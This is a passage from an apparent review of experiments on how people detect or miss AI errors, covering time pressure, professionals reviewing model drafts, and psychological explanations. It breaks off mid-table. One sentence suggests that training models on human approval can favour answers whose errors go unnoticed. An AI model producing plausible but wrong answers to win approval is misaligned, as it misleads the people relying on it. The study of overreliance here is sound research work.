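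Relying on a chatbot can also make more sense when time is short. When the chatbot's advice was right, frequent users were more accurate than people working alone, by 33 points with no time limit and 39 points with a 30-second limit. When the advice was wrong, they were less accurate, by 27 and 21 points respectively. On these figures, the chatbot could be wrong up to about 56% of the time before it lowered average accuracy with no limit, and up to about 65% of the time with the 30-second limit. The comparison is rough because people chose how often to open the chat.

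### A deadline compared with the risk of losing money

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared a deadline with another kind of pressure. They asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task people get right only about 55% of the time. Participants first judged each review without help, then saw a verdict from a simple text classifier, not a language model, and could change their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, and another also saw the words associated with it highlighted. A third saw an explanation by ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to justify the verdict whether or not it was right.

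All participants judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. Under the basic rule, they earned 50 cents for each correct answer. Under the loss rule, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. Under the deadline rule, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

Under the basic rule, ChatGPT's explanations made people more likely to adopt correct advice and to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong. The deadline significantly reduced both (p < 0.01 for each) and cancelled the benefit. With highlighting, the deadline also reduced both. Without any explanation, the deadline barely changed how often people adopted correct advice, but it made them give up correct answers more often.

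People facing the 30-second deadline took an average of 20 seconds, so part of the effect came from the pace they chose. One participant described simply going along with the AI in the timed rounds.

The risk of losing money slowed people down instead. They took 40% longer over their first judgment than under the basic rule and 10% longer to consider the advice. The paper also gives an average of 30 seconds per review for both rules, which is hard to reconcile with these increases. The extra time hardly changed their accuracy. They became slightly worse at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong, by 6% without an explanation and 8% with one from ChatGPT. Most people cannot tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, so thinking for longer may not have helped much.

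### Deadlines with other kinds of AI advice

Two further sets of experiments used no language model. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had people choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying written rules to a list of symptoms. An AI system recommended the best medicine for 60% of the aliens, a valid but weaker one for 20%, and a wrong one for 20%. In the time-pressure condition, a timer showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien, but people could exceed it without penalty. The researchers counted overreliance whenever a person gave the same answer as the AI and it was not the best one.

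| Experiment | When people saw the advice | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer | Time per alien, no timer | Time per alien, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Before answering | 51% | 56% | 48 seconds | 39 seconds |
| First | After a first answer | 37% | 42% | 65 seconds | 56 seconds |
| First | Varied, sometimes never | 59% | 65% | 61 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Second | Before answering | 41% | 59% | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
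| Second | After a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Second | Varied, sometimes never | 50% | 44% | 76 seconds | 54 seconds |

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. The researchers had predicted that the timer would increase overreliance when the advice came first, but the increase was not significant (p = 0.13). People who had already worked with the timer kept working quickly after it was removed, which made the timed and untimed blocks harder to compare.

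The second experiment avoided this problem by assigning each of 316 people to work either with the timer or without it throughout. Among people who saw the advice before answering, overreliance was 18 points higher with the timer (p = 0.008). The increase was smaller among those who answered before seeing the advice, and overreliance was slightly lower with the timer among those for whom the timing of the advice varied. The evidence that the timer increased overreliance thus comes from one arrangement in one of the two experiments.

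Even there, accuracy fell only from 77% to 74%. The AI gave poor advice for 40% of the aliens, so an 18-point rise in overreliance affected about 7 in every 100 aliens. The weaker medicines also earned half credit.

The effect of a deadline may also depend on which stage of the decision it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe research by Cao and colleagues in which people made a judgment, saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise their judgment. Cutting the time for the first judgment did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and cutting the time for revision usually reduced it. People with no time to reconsider tend to keep their first answer, whether or not it is right.

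In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from an image-analysis program. For half of the images, they had a 10-second countdown, and the image blurred after 7.5 seconds. The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the program's estimate) to 1 (adopting it). Average reliance was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it (p = 0.005).

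The researchers had also expected the countdown to strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to accept a wrong estimate because it resembles one's own mistake. Instead, the countdown weakened the link between how close the program's estimate was to an expert's own and how closely the expert then followed it.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) appear to analyse the same experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, so their results are not independent confirmation. They counted how often wrong advice overturned a correct estimate, meaning one on the right side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold for DNA sequencing. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7% each. Each set of 280 includes assessments in which the program was right, so the percentage is not an overreliance rate.

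When wrong advice overturned a correct estimate, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The paper takes this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But each average is based on 19 cases with a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Lower sensitivity or more acceptance

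A deadline could lower people's sensitivity or only shift their response bias towards acceptance. Swaroop and colleagues' results can't show which, because their paper gives rates only for poor advice. The pathologists gave more weight to the program's estimates under the countdown, which looks like greater acceptance, but the papers don't report whether the increase was larger for good estimates or bad ones.

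Haduong and Smith's results are more informative. Among people who saw ChatGPT's explanations, those under the deadline adopted correct advice less often and abandoned correct answers more often, which is a loss of sensitivity. Haduong and Smith attribute the decline to heavier reliance on the AI. That explanation better fits the group without explanations, who were more easily misled under the deadline but adopted correct advice about as often as without it.

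Shaw and Nave's rates give a sensitivity (d') of 0.19 and a response bias (c) of 0.76 without a time limit. With 30 seconds per puzzle, d' was −0.14 and c was 0.52. Taken at face value, people under the limit could no longer tell wrong advice from right, and they rejected more of both.

The apparent rise in rejection may come from how the researchers handled puzzles on which time ran out. Their results for the second experiment imply that people under the limit rejected wrong advice in 27.7% of trials, but their pooled analysis implies 20.0% for the same people. The two figures would agree if time ran out in about a tenth of the trials with wrong advice and the pooled analysis excluded that tenth. Also removing the same share of trials with right advice gives a c of 0.75, almost the same as without a limit, and a d' of −0.18.

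On either calculation, the time limit did not make people more inclined to accept advice. The drop in sensitivity is less certain, because the limit's effect on how often people followed advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = 0.10). The two experiments that can separate sensitivity from bias therefore tentatively suggest that time limits reduce sensitivity. In both, however, people were poor at recognizing wrong advice even without a deadline, so they had less sensitivity to lose than people who can normally catch an error by working through it.

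### A short time for the whole task

People who have one deadline for a whole task can spend any spare time on checking or on something else. Zhi and colleagues asked 393 people to act as city councillors and write an essay on whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. Participants had seven documents of varying relevance and reliability, and either 10 or 30 minutes to finish. In a pilot without a time limit, people took about 20 minutes. Some participants could use a GPT-4o chatbot loaded with the documents, either throughout or only in the first or last third of their time.

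Essays earned a point for each valid argument, reference to a document or comment on a source's reliability, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. Afterwards, participants judged how trustworthy each document was.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Trustworthiness judged correctly, 10 minutes | Trustworthiness judged correctly, 30 minutes |
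|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 28.5% | 37.7% |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 28.3% | 34.0% |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 35.6% | 39.0% |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 35.3% | 44.3% |

Extra time helped people who started without the chatbot much more than people who had it from the start, a statistically significant difference. The evidence from comparisons within each time limit is weaker. With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote significantly better essays than those who got it late, but not significantly better ones than those who never had it. With 30 minutes, no single difference in essay score between the four groups was significant.

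The experiment did not measure error detection, and participants probably had few errors to find, since the researchers' own testing found no case in which the chatbot misrepresented a document. Among people who started without the chatbot, those given 30 minutes consulted many more documents while writing than those given 10, and they made about two more arguments that had not appeared in any chatbot reply they received. With the extra time, people who had the chatbot from the start consulted hardly any more documents and added fewer than 0.3 such arguments. In the 30-minute condition, people with constant access were also significantly worse at judging the documents' trustworthiness than people without the chatbot. If the chatbot had made mistakes, a longer deadline alone would probably not have led many of its users back to the documents.

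### Time spent and errors caught

The time people spend on an answer, which researchers sometimes treat as a sign of careful checking, also includes time spent reading a long reply, struggling with a hard question or hesitating between two answers. The risk of losing money made Haduong and Smith's participants slower but no more accurate. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, and accepted most of the wrong ones.

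People take longer over hard questions, and models make more mistakes on them, so long checking times can go with poor detection even if checking helps. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Levy and colleagues in which people annotating clinical texts took longer but were less accurate when the AI's recommendation was incorrect than when it was correct. They may have taken longer because they noticed something was wrong but couldn't correct it.

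Comparing fast people with slow people doesn't reliably show whether haste causes overreliance either. Swaroop and colleagues report that people who overrelied more also answered faster, but those people may have needed less time because they had already decided to trust the AI. The strength of the link is also unclear. The paper gives correlations of −0.04 and −0.02 with p-values below 0.001, but each analysis had fewer than 140 people, and correlations that small can't have p-values that low in a sample of that size. The figures may be regression slopes that the paper mislabels as correlations.

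Random assignment removes these problems but shows only the effect of having more time, because people decide how to use that time. Records of what people looked at are more informative. In the video experiment by Møller and colleagues, false answers did far less harm to people who had watched the part of the video that contained the true answer. Watching that part could take a few seconds, whereas a person could spend several minutes rereading the assistant's reply without seeing the evidence against it.

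## Tests of professionals reviewing model output in their own field

Most participants in the experiments described so far were laypeople, or students working outside their own subject. Professionals who check a model's work in their own field should do better, for three possible reasons. They may already know the fact the model got wrong. They may know which parts of a model's output tend to contain errors and look harder there. Or they may trust their own judgment enough to overrule the model.

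### Physicians answering patients' messages

More than 100 health systems use AI to help doctors answer messages from patients, according to *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* (Medical Economics). Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation to test how well doctors check AI-written replies (*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, *npj Digital Medicine*). They gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the replies contained serious errors.

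| Error in the draft | What a physician needed to catch it |
|---|---|
| A misspelled medicine name | Close reading |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of current guidance |
| Failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot | An independent look at the patient's symptoms |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug | An independent look at the patient's symptoms |

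The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 physicians would catch the errors in four faulty drafts. Between 13 and 15 physicians missed each error, so detection rates ranged from 25% to 35%. On average, each physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four.

Lack of medical knowledge can't explain most of these misses. Primary care physicians learn to recognize the signs of blood clots and ketoacidosis, and the child in the fourth case had textbook symptoms. But the draft reply gave generic advice about stomach viruses that could be sound for another child. Only five of the 20 physicians caught the error, which required diagnosing the patient from the original message instead of judging whether the reply read well.

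After the simulation, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. This is plausible, since 22% of the drafts contained errors, a lower share than in most of the experiments with laypeople, but the researchers did not vary that share to test it. All the physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation also can't show how many would have overlooked the same symptoms when writing a reply from scratch.

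### Diagnosis with faulty advice

Doctors trained to question AI might catch more of its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional reference material. Half got unmodified recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases.

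Doctors who got unmodified advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who got some faulty advice. The two groups averaged 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively, on a broader score that also covered the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the advice in the second group was sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the 14.4-point gap in first diagnoses came entirely from the other three, where it would be about 29 points. Many doctors evidently still reached the right diagnosis in those cases, because they either rejected the faulty advice or never consulted it. The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable, but not whether the training helped, because everyone in it had taken the training.

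Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, instead studied errors that a model made on its own. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it used. The answers came from Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model that anyone can download. The study tested 46 doctors who treat skin conditions, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after specialist training. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering alone, they saw CORA's answer and passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could then change their own.

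The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and what happened in those cases can be worked out from the published counts.

| Doctors' accuracy | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing CORA's answer | 73% | 52% |
| After seeing it | 90% | 34% |

The error recovery rate was therefore 34%. The doctor was right at first in 48 of the 92 decisions and kept the right answer in 31 of them. In the other 17 (35%), the doctor gave it up, which is overreliance by the strict definition. In the remaining 44 decisions, the doctor was wrong at first, CORA was also wrong, and reading the passages never led the doctor to the right answer.

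Doctors also resisted CORA's wrong answers far more often when they judged that no passage supported them. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 such decisions, compared with only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one passage supported the wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without containing the evidence needed to establish it. However, the doctors judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by it may have judged them more generously. The numbers are also small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad passages at random.

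CORA still did much more good than harm, because it was right seven times out of eight. It led to 110 corrections, and doctors replaced a right answer with a wrong one 23 times. The counts imply that in six of those 23, CORA's answer had matched the doctor's original one, so it can't have caused every mistake.

### Programmers judging ChatGPT's answers

Programmers can often test an answer by running the code, an advantage doctors usually lack. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. They first checked GPT-3.5's answers to 517 questions and found errors in 52%. They then asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to rate the correctness of ChatGPT's answer and a human answer to each of up to eight questions. ChatGPT had answered five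 of the eight wrongly. Participants had 20 minutes in total and completed about five questions on average. They could run code and search the web, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

Participants identified 61% of the wrong ChatGPT answers. The paper does not give a false-alarm rate with this figure. Participants also saw a human answer to every question, and four said they compared the two to find mistakes, which someone who asks only a chatbot can't do.

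Every participant ran part of at least one answer to test it, but they often missed errors that took more work to check, such as those that required reading long documentation. Seven said that ChatGPT's clear and logical explanations had misled them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Yet Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between participants' familiarity with a topic and whether they missed errors in answers about it. This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter, because the group was small and participants could skip questions on unfamiliar topics, where a lack of knowledge would have mattered most.

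### Teachers judging an AI's ratings

Professionals also review a model's judgments, such as grades or assessments. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this with an AI system of the same name, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The system scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on each of ten qualities, such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing.

Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos without AI. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong but did not say that some scores had been altered. Of the 120 scores analyzed, 26 were planted errors, each differing from the system's original score by at least two points.

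The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the correct scores. They could tell wrong scores from right ones moderately well (d' = 1.13) but were inclined to accept both (c = 0.72). With the same sensitivity and no response bias, they would have caught about 71% of the errors and objected to about 29% of the correct scores. Detection rose with the size of the error, from 29% for errors of two points to 41% for three and 55% for four. The experts also caught more of the scores that were too generous (51%) than of those that were too harsh (40%), although there were only nine generous scores and 17 harsh ones.

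These were errors of assessment rather than fact. Teachers can reasonably disagree about whether a video's pacing suits beginners, and the experts' own scores agreed only moderately before they saw the AI's (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the "missed" errors may therefore have been scores that an expert considered fair. One researcher also set the reference scores with the help of the AI's comments, which adds uncertainty. However, the experts' ability to separate planted errors from correct scores hardly changed when the team used reference scores based only on the experts' unaided ratings.

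### Novices compared with experts

The detection rates for doctors, programmers and teachers aren't directly comparable with those for laypeople, because the groups did different tasks. Better evidence comes from experiments in which people with different levels of experience did the same task.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, recruited 20 radiology trainees. Ten were in their first three years, and ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a placement in breast imaging. Each read 15 invented cases written by GPT-4 Turbo and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or another scan in a few months. The cases came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk and a short interpretation. For each case, participants saw at random either the right estimate or one that was wrong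 by at least 33 percentage points.

Two other studies make similar comparisons with AI that is not a language model. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in the wall of an artery) with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

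| Task and measure | Readers | Comparison | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written breast cases, right next step | Years 1–3 | 77.3% with right advice | 45.3% |
| | Years 4–5 | 90.7% with right advice | 89.3% |
| Mammograms, right category | Inexperienced | 79.7% with right advice | 19.8% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81.3% with right advice | 24.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% with right advice | 45.5% |
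| Brain scans, rated unremarkable despite the AI's false alarm | Inexperienced | 63.3% without AI | 23.3% |
| | Moderately experienced | 60.0% without AI | 46.7% |
| | Very experienced | 63.3% without AI | 63.3% |

Wrong advice did less harm to more experienced readers in all three studies. On average, it did not affect very experienced readers of brain scans, but very experienced readers of mammograms were still wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong.

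The form of the cases may explain part of this variation. The breast cases were written descriptions, so participants didn't have to find anything in an image. A fourth-year trainee who reads a description of a suspicious lump knows that an estimate of low risk must be wrong. A mammogram is open to more interpretation, so a suggestion can more easily sway the reader. The senior trainees, who were almost never misled by the written cases, may therefore be misled more often when the findings themselves are in doubt.

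Two of the comparisons also lack a condition without AI, so they can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of right advice. First- to third-year trainees were 32 points less accurate with wrong estimates than with right ones, but part of that gap may exist because the right estimates helped them. Their seniors did about equally well with either, so they may have made little use of the estimates. Only the brain scan study compares wrong advice with no advice, and it appears to have had just three readers at each level.

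In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency physicians in Seoul write discharge notes for 50 patients, first by hand and then by editing drafts from a language model. One draft included a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians removed the error, and the least experienced left it in. One error missed by one physician is weak evidence, though it is consistent with the other results. All six had written a note for the same patient earlier in the study, which probably made the error easier to recognize.

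### Which part of expertise helps

#### Knowing the fact

Experts can miss errors that fall outside what they know. In one of the videos in the EduPanel study, the narrator said that DNA is copied in the first phase of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Cells copy their DNA before meiosis begins. The AI detected the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they rated the video alone, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The experts had teaching experience, but not necessarily in biology. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, by contrast, a scientist noticed a chronological error about their own work that a model developer had missed.

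Experts' knowledge helps them catch errors only if something prompts them to use it. The primary care physicians knew about blood clots, but the draft drew their attention to other things. The trainee radiologists had a much simpler task. They had to choose a next step for every case, which made them think about the diagnosis whether or not they suspected the AI. This may be one reason the senior trainees did so much better than the physicians editing messages, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

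#### Knowing where errors occur

There is the least evidence on whether knowing a model's typical errors helps reviewers. A programmer who learns that language models invent functions, or a doctor who learns that they omit urgent warnings, could check for those errors first. In Kabir and colleagues' manual review of 517 answers, faulty logic accounted for 48% of the code errors and wrong syntax for only 2%. A programmer who knew this would spend little time checking syntax and more time checking whether the code solved the problem. But the researchers did not test whether people who knew about this pattern caught more errors.

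A direct test of whether learning about a particular model's mistakes helps people detect errors would compare people with the same knowledge of a subject, only some of whom had learned which mistakes the model makes. Qazi and colleagues' trial comes closest, since the doctors had learned about the capabilities of language models, but it had no untrained group and so couldn't measure the benefit. General experience with chatbots may not be enough, since the frequent users in Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's study believed false chatbot texts about health as readily as other people.

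#### Trusting one's own judgment

The brain scan study gives the clearest sign that readers' confidence matters separately from their knowledge. Without AI, readers at all three experience levels rated 60% to 63% of the scans that the AI falsely flagged as unremarkable. When the AI marked an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers changed their ratings much more than the very experienced ones. The two groups had done about equally well on this measure without AI, so the difference must come at least partly from how they weighed the AI's marks against their own judgment. With so few readers, though, a couple of unusually trusting or stubborn people could have produced much of the pattern.

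The trainee radiologists rated their confidence in each AI estimate on a five-point scale. When the estimate was wrong, the median rating was 3 among the junior trainees and 1 among the senior ones. When it was right, the medians were 4 and 5. The senior trainees trusted the right estimates more than the juniors did and the wrong ones less. Suspicion of AI alone would not explain this pattern, which requires knowledge as well as self-confidence.

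Self-confidence without that knowledge would make people reject good advice too. Doctors in the CORA experiment did not adopt CORA's answer 36% of the time when it was right and they had started with a wrong one, and they kept their own answer 65% of the time when they had started with the right one and CORA was wrong. If both count as rejecting the advice, d' is 0.74 and c is almost zero, so the doctors favoured neither CORA's answers nor their own. By a similar calculation, Bo and colleagues' lay participants had a d' of 0.26 and a c of 0.28 on law school questions when the advice came without a disclaimer or other change. The doctors seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad and less inclined to accept advice overall. However, the tasks differed, and the doctors had to examine the evidence before making a final choice.

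### The gap between noticing an error and correcting it

Detecting an error and correcting it are separate steps, and several of these studies measured only one of them. Biro and colleagues looked at the messages the physicians sent, so a physician who sensed a problem in a draft but made an inadequate change would count as having missed the error. The medical reference service epocrates accordingly describes the errors as "insufficiently addressed" by 13 to 15 participants.

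Of the 20 physicians, seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since 13 to 15 physicians left each error in place, between four and eight must have edited something else in the draft. They may have softened the tone or added a detail while overlooking the danger. Edits are therefore poor evidence that a professional has checked a draft.

Experts who recognize an error in the AI's score have no reason to change their own if it was already fair. Dong and colleagues stress that their experts often recognized faulty AI scores but rarely revised their own. The experts changed 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Moving towards the planted error would be more worrying, but only 17% of the revisions made after a planted error did so, or about 11 of 312 ratings (under 4%).

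The experts failed to object to more than half of the planted errors, but the errors hardly ever affected their own scores, perhaps because they had recorded a score before seeing the AI's. The physicians who edited messages had not written their own replies first, so any error they missed went to the patient. The same detection rate can therefore lead to very different amounts of harm, depending on whether people use the model's output as a second opinion or as a first draft.

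Experts who keep their own scores benefit less when the AI is right. Where the researchers left the AI's ratings unaltered, the experts' average distance from the reference fell only from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw those ratings. No group scored the videos a second time without AI, so some of this improvement may have come from the repeat scoring itself.

The trainee radiologists both classified each finding and chose a next step. Among the junior trainees, wrong AI estimates lowered the share of correct classifications by 19 percentage points, from 57.3% to 38.7%, and the share of correct next steps by 32 points. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues take this as a sign that trainees who read the findings correctly may still follow the AI's wrong recommendation. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two scales have different categories and accuracy started at a different level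 on each.

Editing can also make a good draft worse. In the discharge note study, three other emergency physicians rated the handwritten notes, the model's drafts and the edited drafts without knowing which was which. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a trial with 17 doctors at an eye department in Kyoto. Half of the doctors edited drafts, and the others wrote from scratch.

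| Document and rating | Written by hand | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency notes, correctness (1–5) | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Emergency notes, completeness (1–5) | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Emergency notes, conciseness (1–5) | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Eye department summaries, overall quality (0–10) | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Eye department referrals, overall quality (0–10) | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

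Editing made the Seoul notes more concise but slightly less correct and complete, while it considerably improved the Kyoto notes. The Seoul team had trained its model on the hospital's own discharge cases, so its drafts had less room for improvement, whereas the Kyoto system used a small general-purpose model to fill in templates. Neither set of ratings measures how often editors detected errors. The Kyoto raters scored each document for false or unsupported statements, but the trial did not count how many of the drafts' errors remained after editing.

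Song and colleagues did look for individual errors. Besides the invented splint and dressing, they found six drafts that left something out. The same item was missing from 21 of the 36 notes that the physicians had written by hand for the same patients. The researchers conclude that most of the omitted details were probably minor. Because professionals often leave out the same things when they write without the model, a count of uncorrected omissions can overstate its influence.

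## Why people accept wrong answers that come with fluent reasons

The physicians in the messaging simulation showed that people can miss errors they know enough to catch. Psychologists had several explanations for such lapses before chatbots existed, and researchers who study AI have added others. Training may also contribute, because developers train models partly on people's approval, and people can approve of answers whose errors they don't notice.

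### Presuming that others are honest

In *Truth-Default Theory* (2014), the communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people in ordinary conversation believe what they hear without considering whether it is true, because most of it is honest and nobody could check it all. They start to question it when something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, a dishonest manner, a story that contradicts itself, a conflict with known facts, or a warning from someone else.

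Clare and Levine (2019), in *Documenting the Truth-Default*, had people list their thoughts about what a speaker had said. Few mentioned honesty unless the researchers had raised it. People lean towards belief even when they know some speakers are lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined about 200 studies and found that people correctly classified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. If identifying a lie counts as detecting an error, sensitivity (d') is about 0.20 and response bias (c) is about 0.18 towards belief.

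The theory is about lies that people tell. Applying it to language models requires a further assumption, because a listener can think a speaker is honest and still doubt that the speaker knows the answer.

### Ease of reading and repetition

A second explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a statement. Familiar statements are easy to take in and are often true, so people treat ease as a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily readable statements true more often.

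Repetition also makes a statement easier to take in. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, and ratings rose for both true and false statements. *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found that repetition raised belief even in statements people knew enough to reject, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots.

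A language model's explanation is usually easy to read and often restates the answer it supports. If ease and repetition persuade people, explanations should increase acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, which would be a shift in response bias.

### The Moses question

Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. They made this mistake even when they read the question aloud and had been told that some questions contained a wrong name. They did notice the error when the question named Nixon instead of Moses.

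Psychologists call it knowledge neglect when a person has the knowledge to catch an error but doesn't use it. Reder and Kusbit (1991), in *Locus of the Moses Illusion*, attribute it to partial matching. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, readers recall the story and accept a rough match between it and the question, because people often misspeak and demanding an exact match would make conversation laborious. Moses fits well enough because he is an Old Testament figure with a famous story about water, while Nixon does not. Reder and Kusbit also found that people were slower and made more mistakes when they had to report the wrong name than when they had to ignore it. Reporting it should have been no harder if people were noticing the name and politely overlooking it.

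Suppose a chatbot replies that Moses took two animals of each kind because every species needed a male and a female to breed after the flood. The reason is sound, but it only supports the number of animals, and the error is the name, which should be Noah. A reader who examines the reasoning will find nothing wrong, and each correct detail makes the reply more like the story the reader remembers. The draft about the child's supposed stomach bug likewise gave sound advice based on a wrong assumption.

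Expertise reduces knowledge neglect but does not eliminate it. In *Expertise Effects in the Moses Illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) had graduate students in biology and history watch for errors while answering questions such as which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil in (they were searching for gold). The students missed fewer errors in their own field, but still missed some even when the wrong word was bold and underlined.

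### Weighing the cost of a check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people choose whether to accept an answer by weighing the effort of checking it against what they stand to gain. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people overrelied less when the AI showed its route as well as its answer, since tracing a route takes less effort than finding one. Explanations that were harder to follow helped less, and larger rewards reduced overreliance.

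In a simple version of this trade-off, checking is worthwhile if

*e* × *s* × *v* > *k*

where *e* is the share of answers that the person believes to be wrong, *s* is the chance that a check would correct a wrong answer, *v* is the gain from correcting it, and *k* is the cost of the effort. Take the paid participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, who earned 20 cents per correct answer. Someone who thought that the chatbot was wrong a tenth of the time, and that a check would correct half of its errors, would value a check at 0.1 × 0.5 × 20, or 1 cent. After learning from feedback that the chatbot was wrong half the time, the same person would value it at 5 cents. Payment raises *v* and feedback raises *e*, so either could have led people to check more.

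### Cognitive surrender

Many psychologists divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, which is reasoning done outside the brain by an AI system. They distinguish two ways of using it. In cognitive offloading, people delegate part of a task but keep thinking about it, as they might with a calculator. In cognitive surrender, they adopt the AI's answer as their own and stop deliberating. Shaw and Nave expect surrender to be most likely when the output is fluent, confident and easy to obtain. They expect people who surrender to reject few answers, give short justifications, and feel confident even when the answers are wrong.

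Their measure is looser than this definition. They count every trial in which a person followed wrong advice as cognitive surrender, and every trial in which a person rejected it and answered correctly as offloading. So a participant who worked through the chatbot's reasoning and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, while one who distrusted the advice and solved the puzzle alone counts as having offloaded, despite delegating nothing.

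### Where the accounts disagree

All five accounts predict that people will accept many wrong answers, but they differ on what would make a reader notice the Moses error in the chatbot's reply.

| Account | Why the reader accepts "Moses" | What should expose the error |
|---|---|---|
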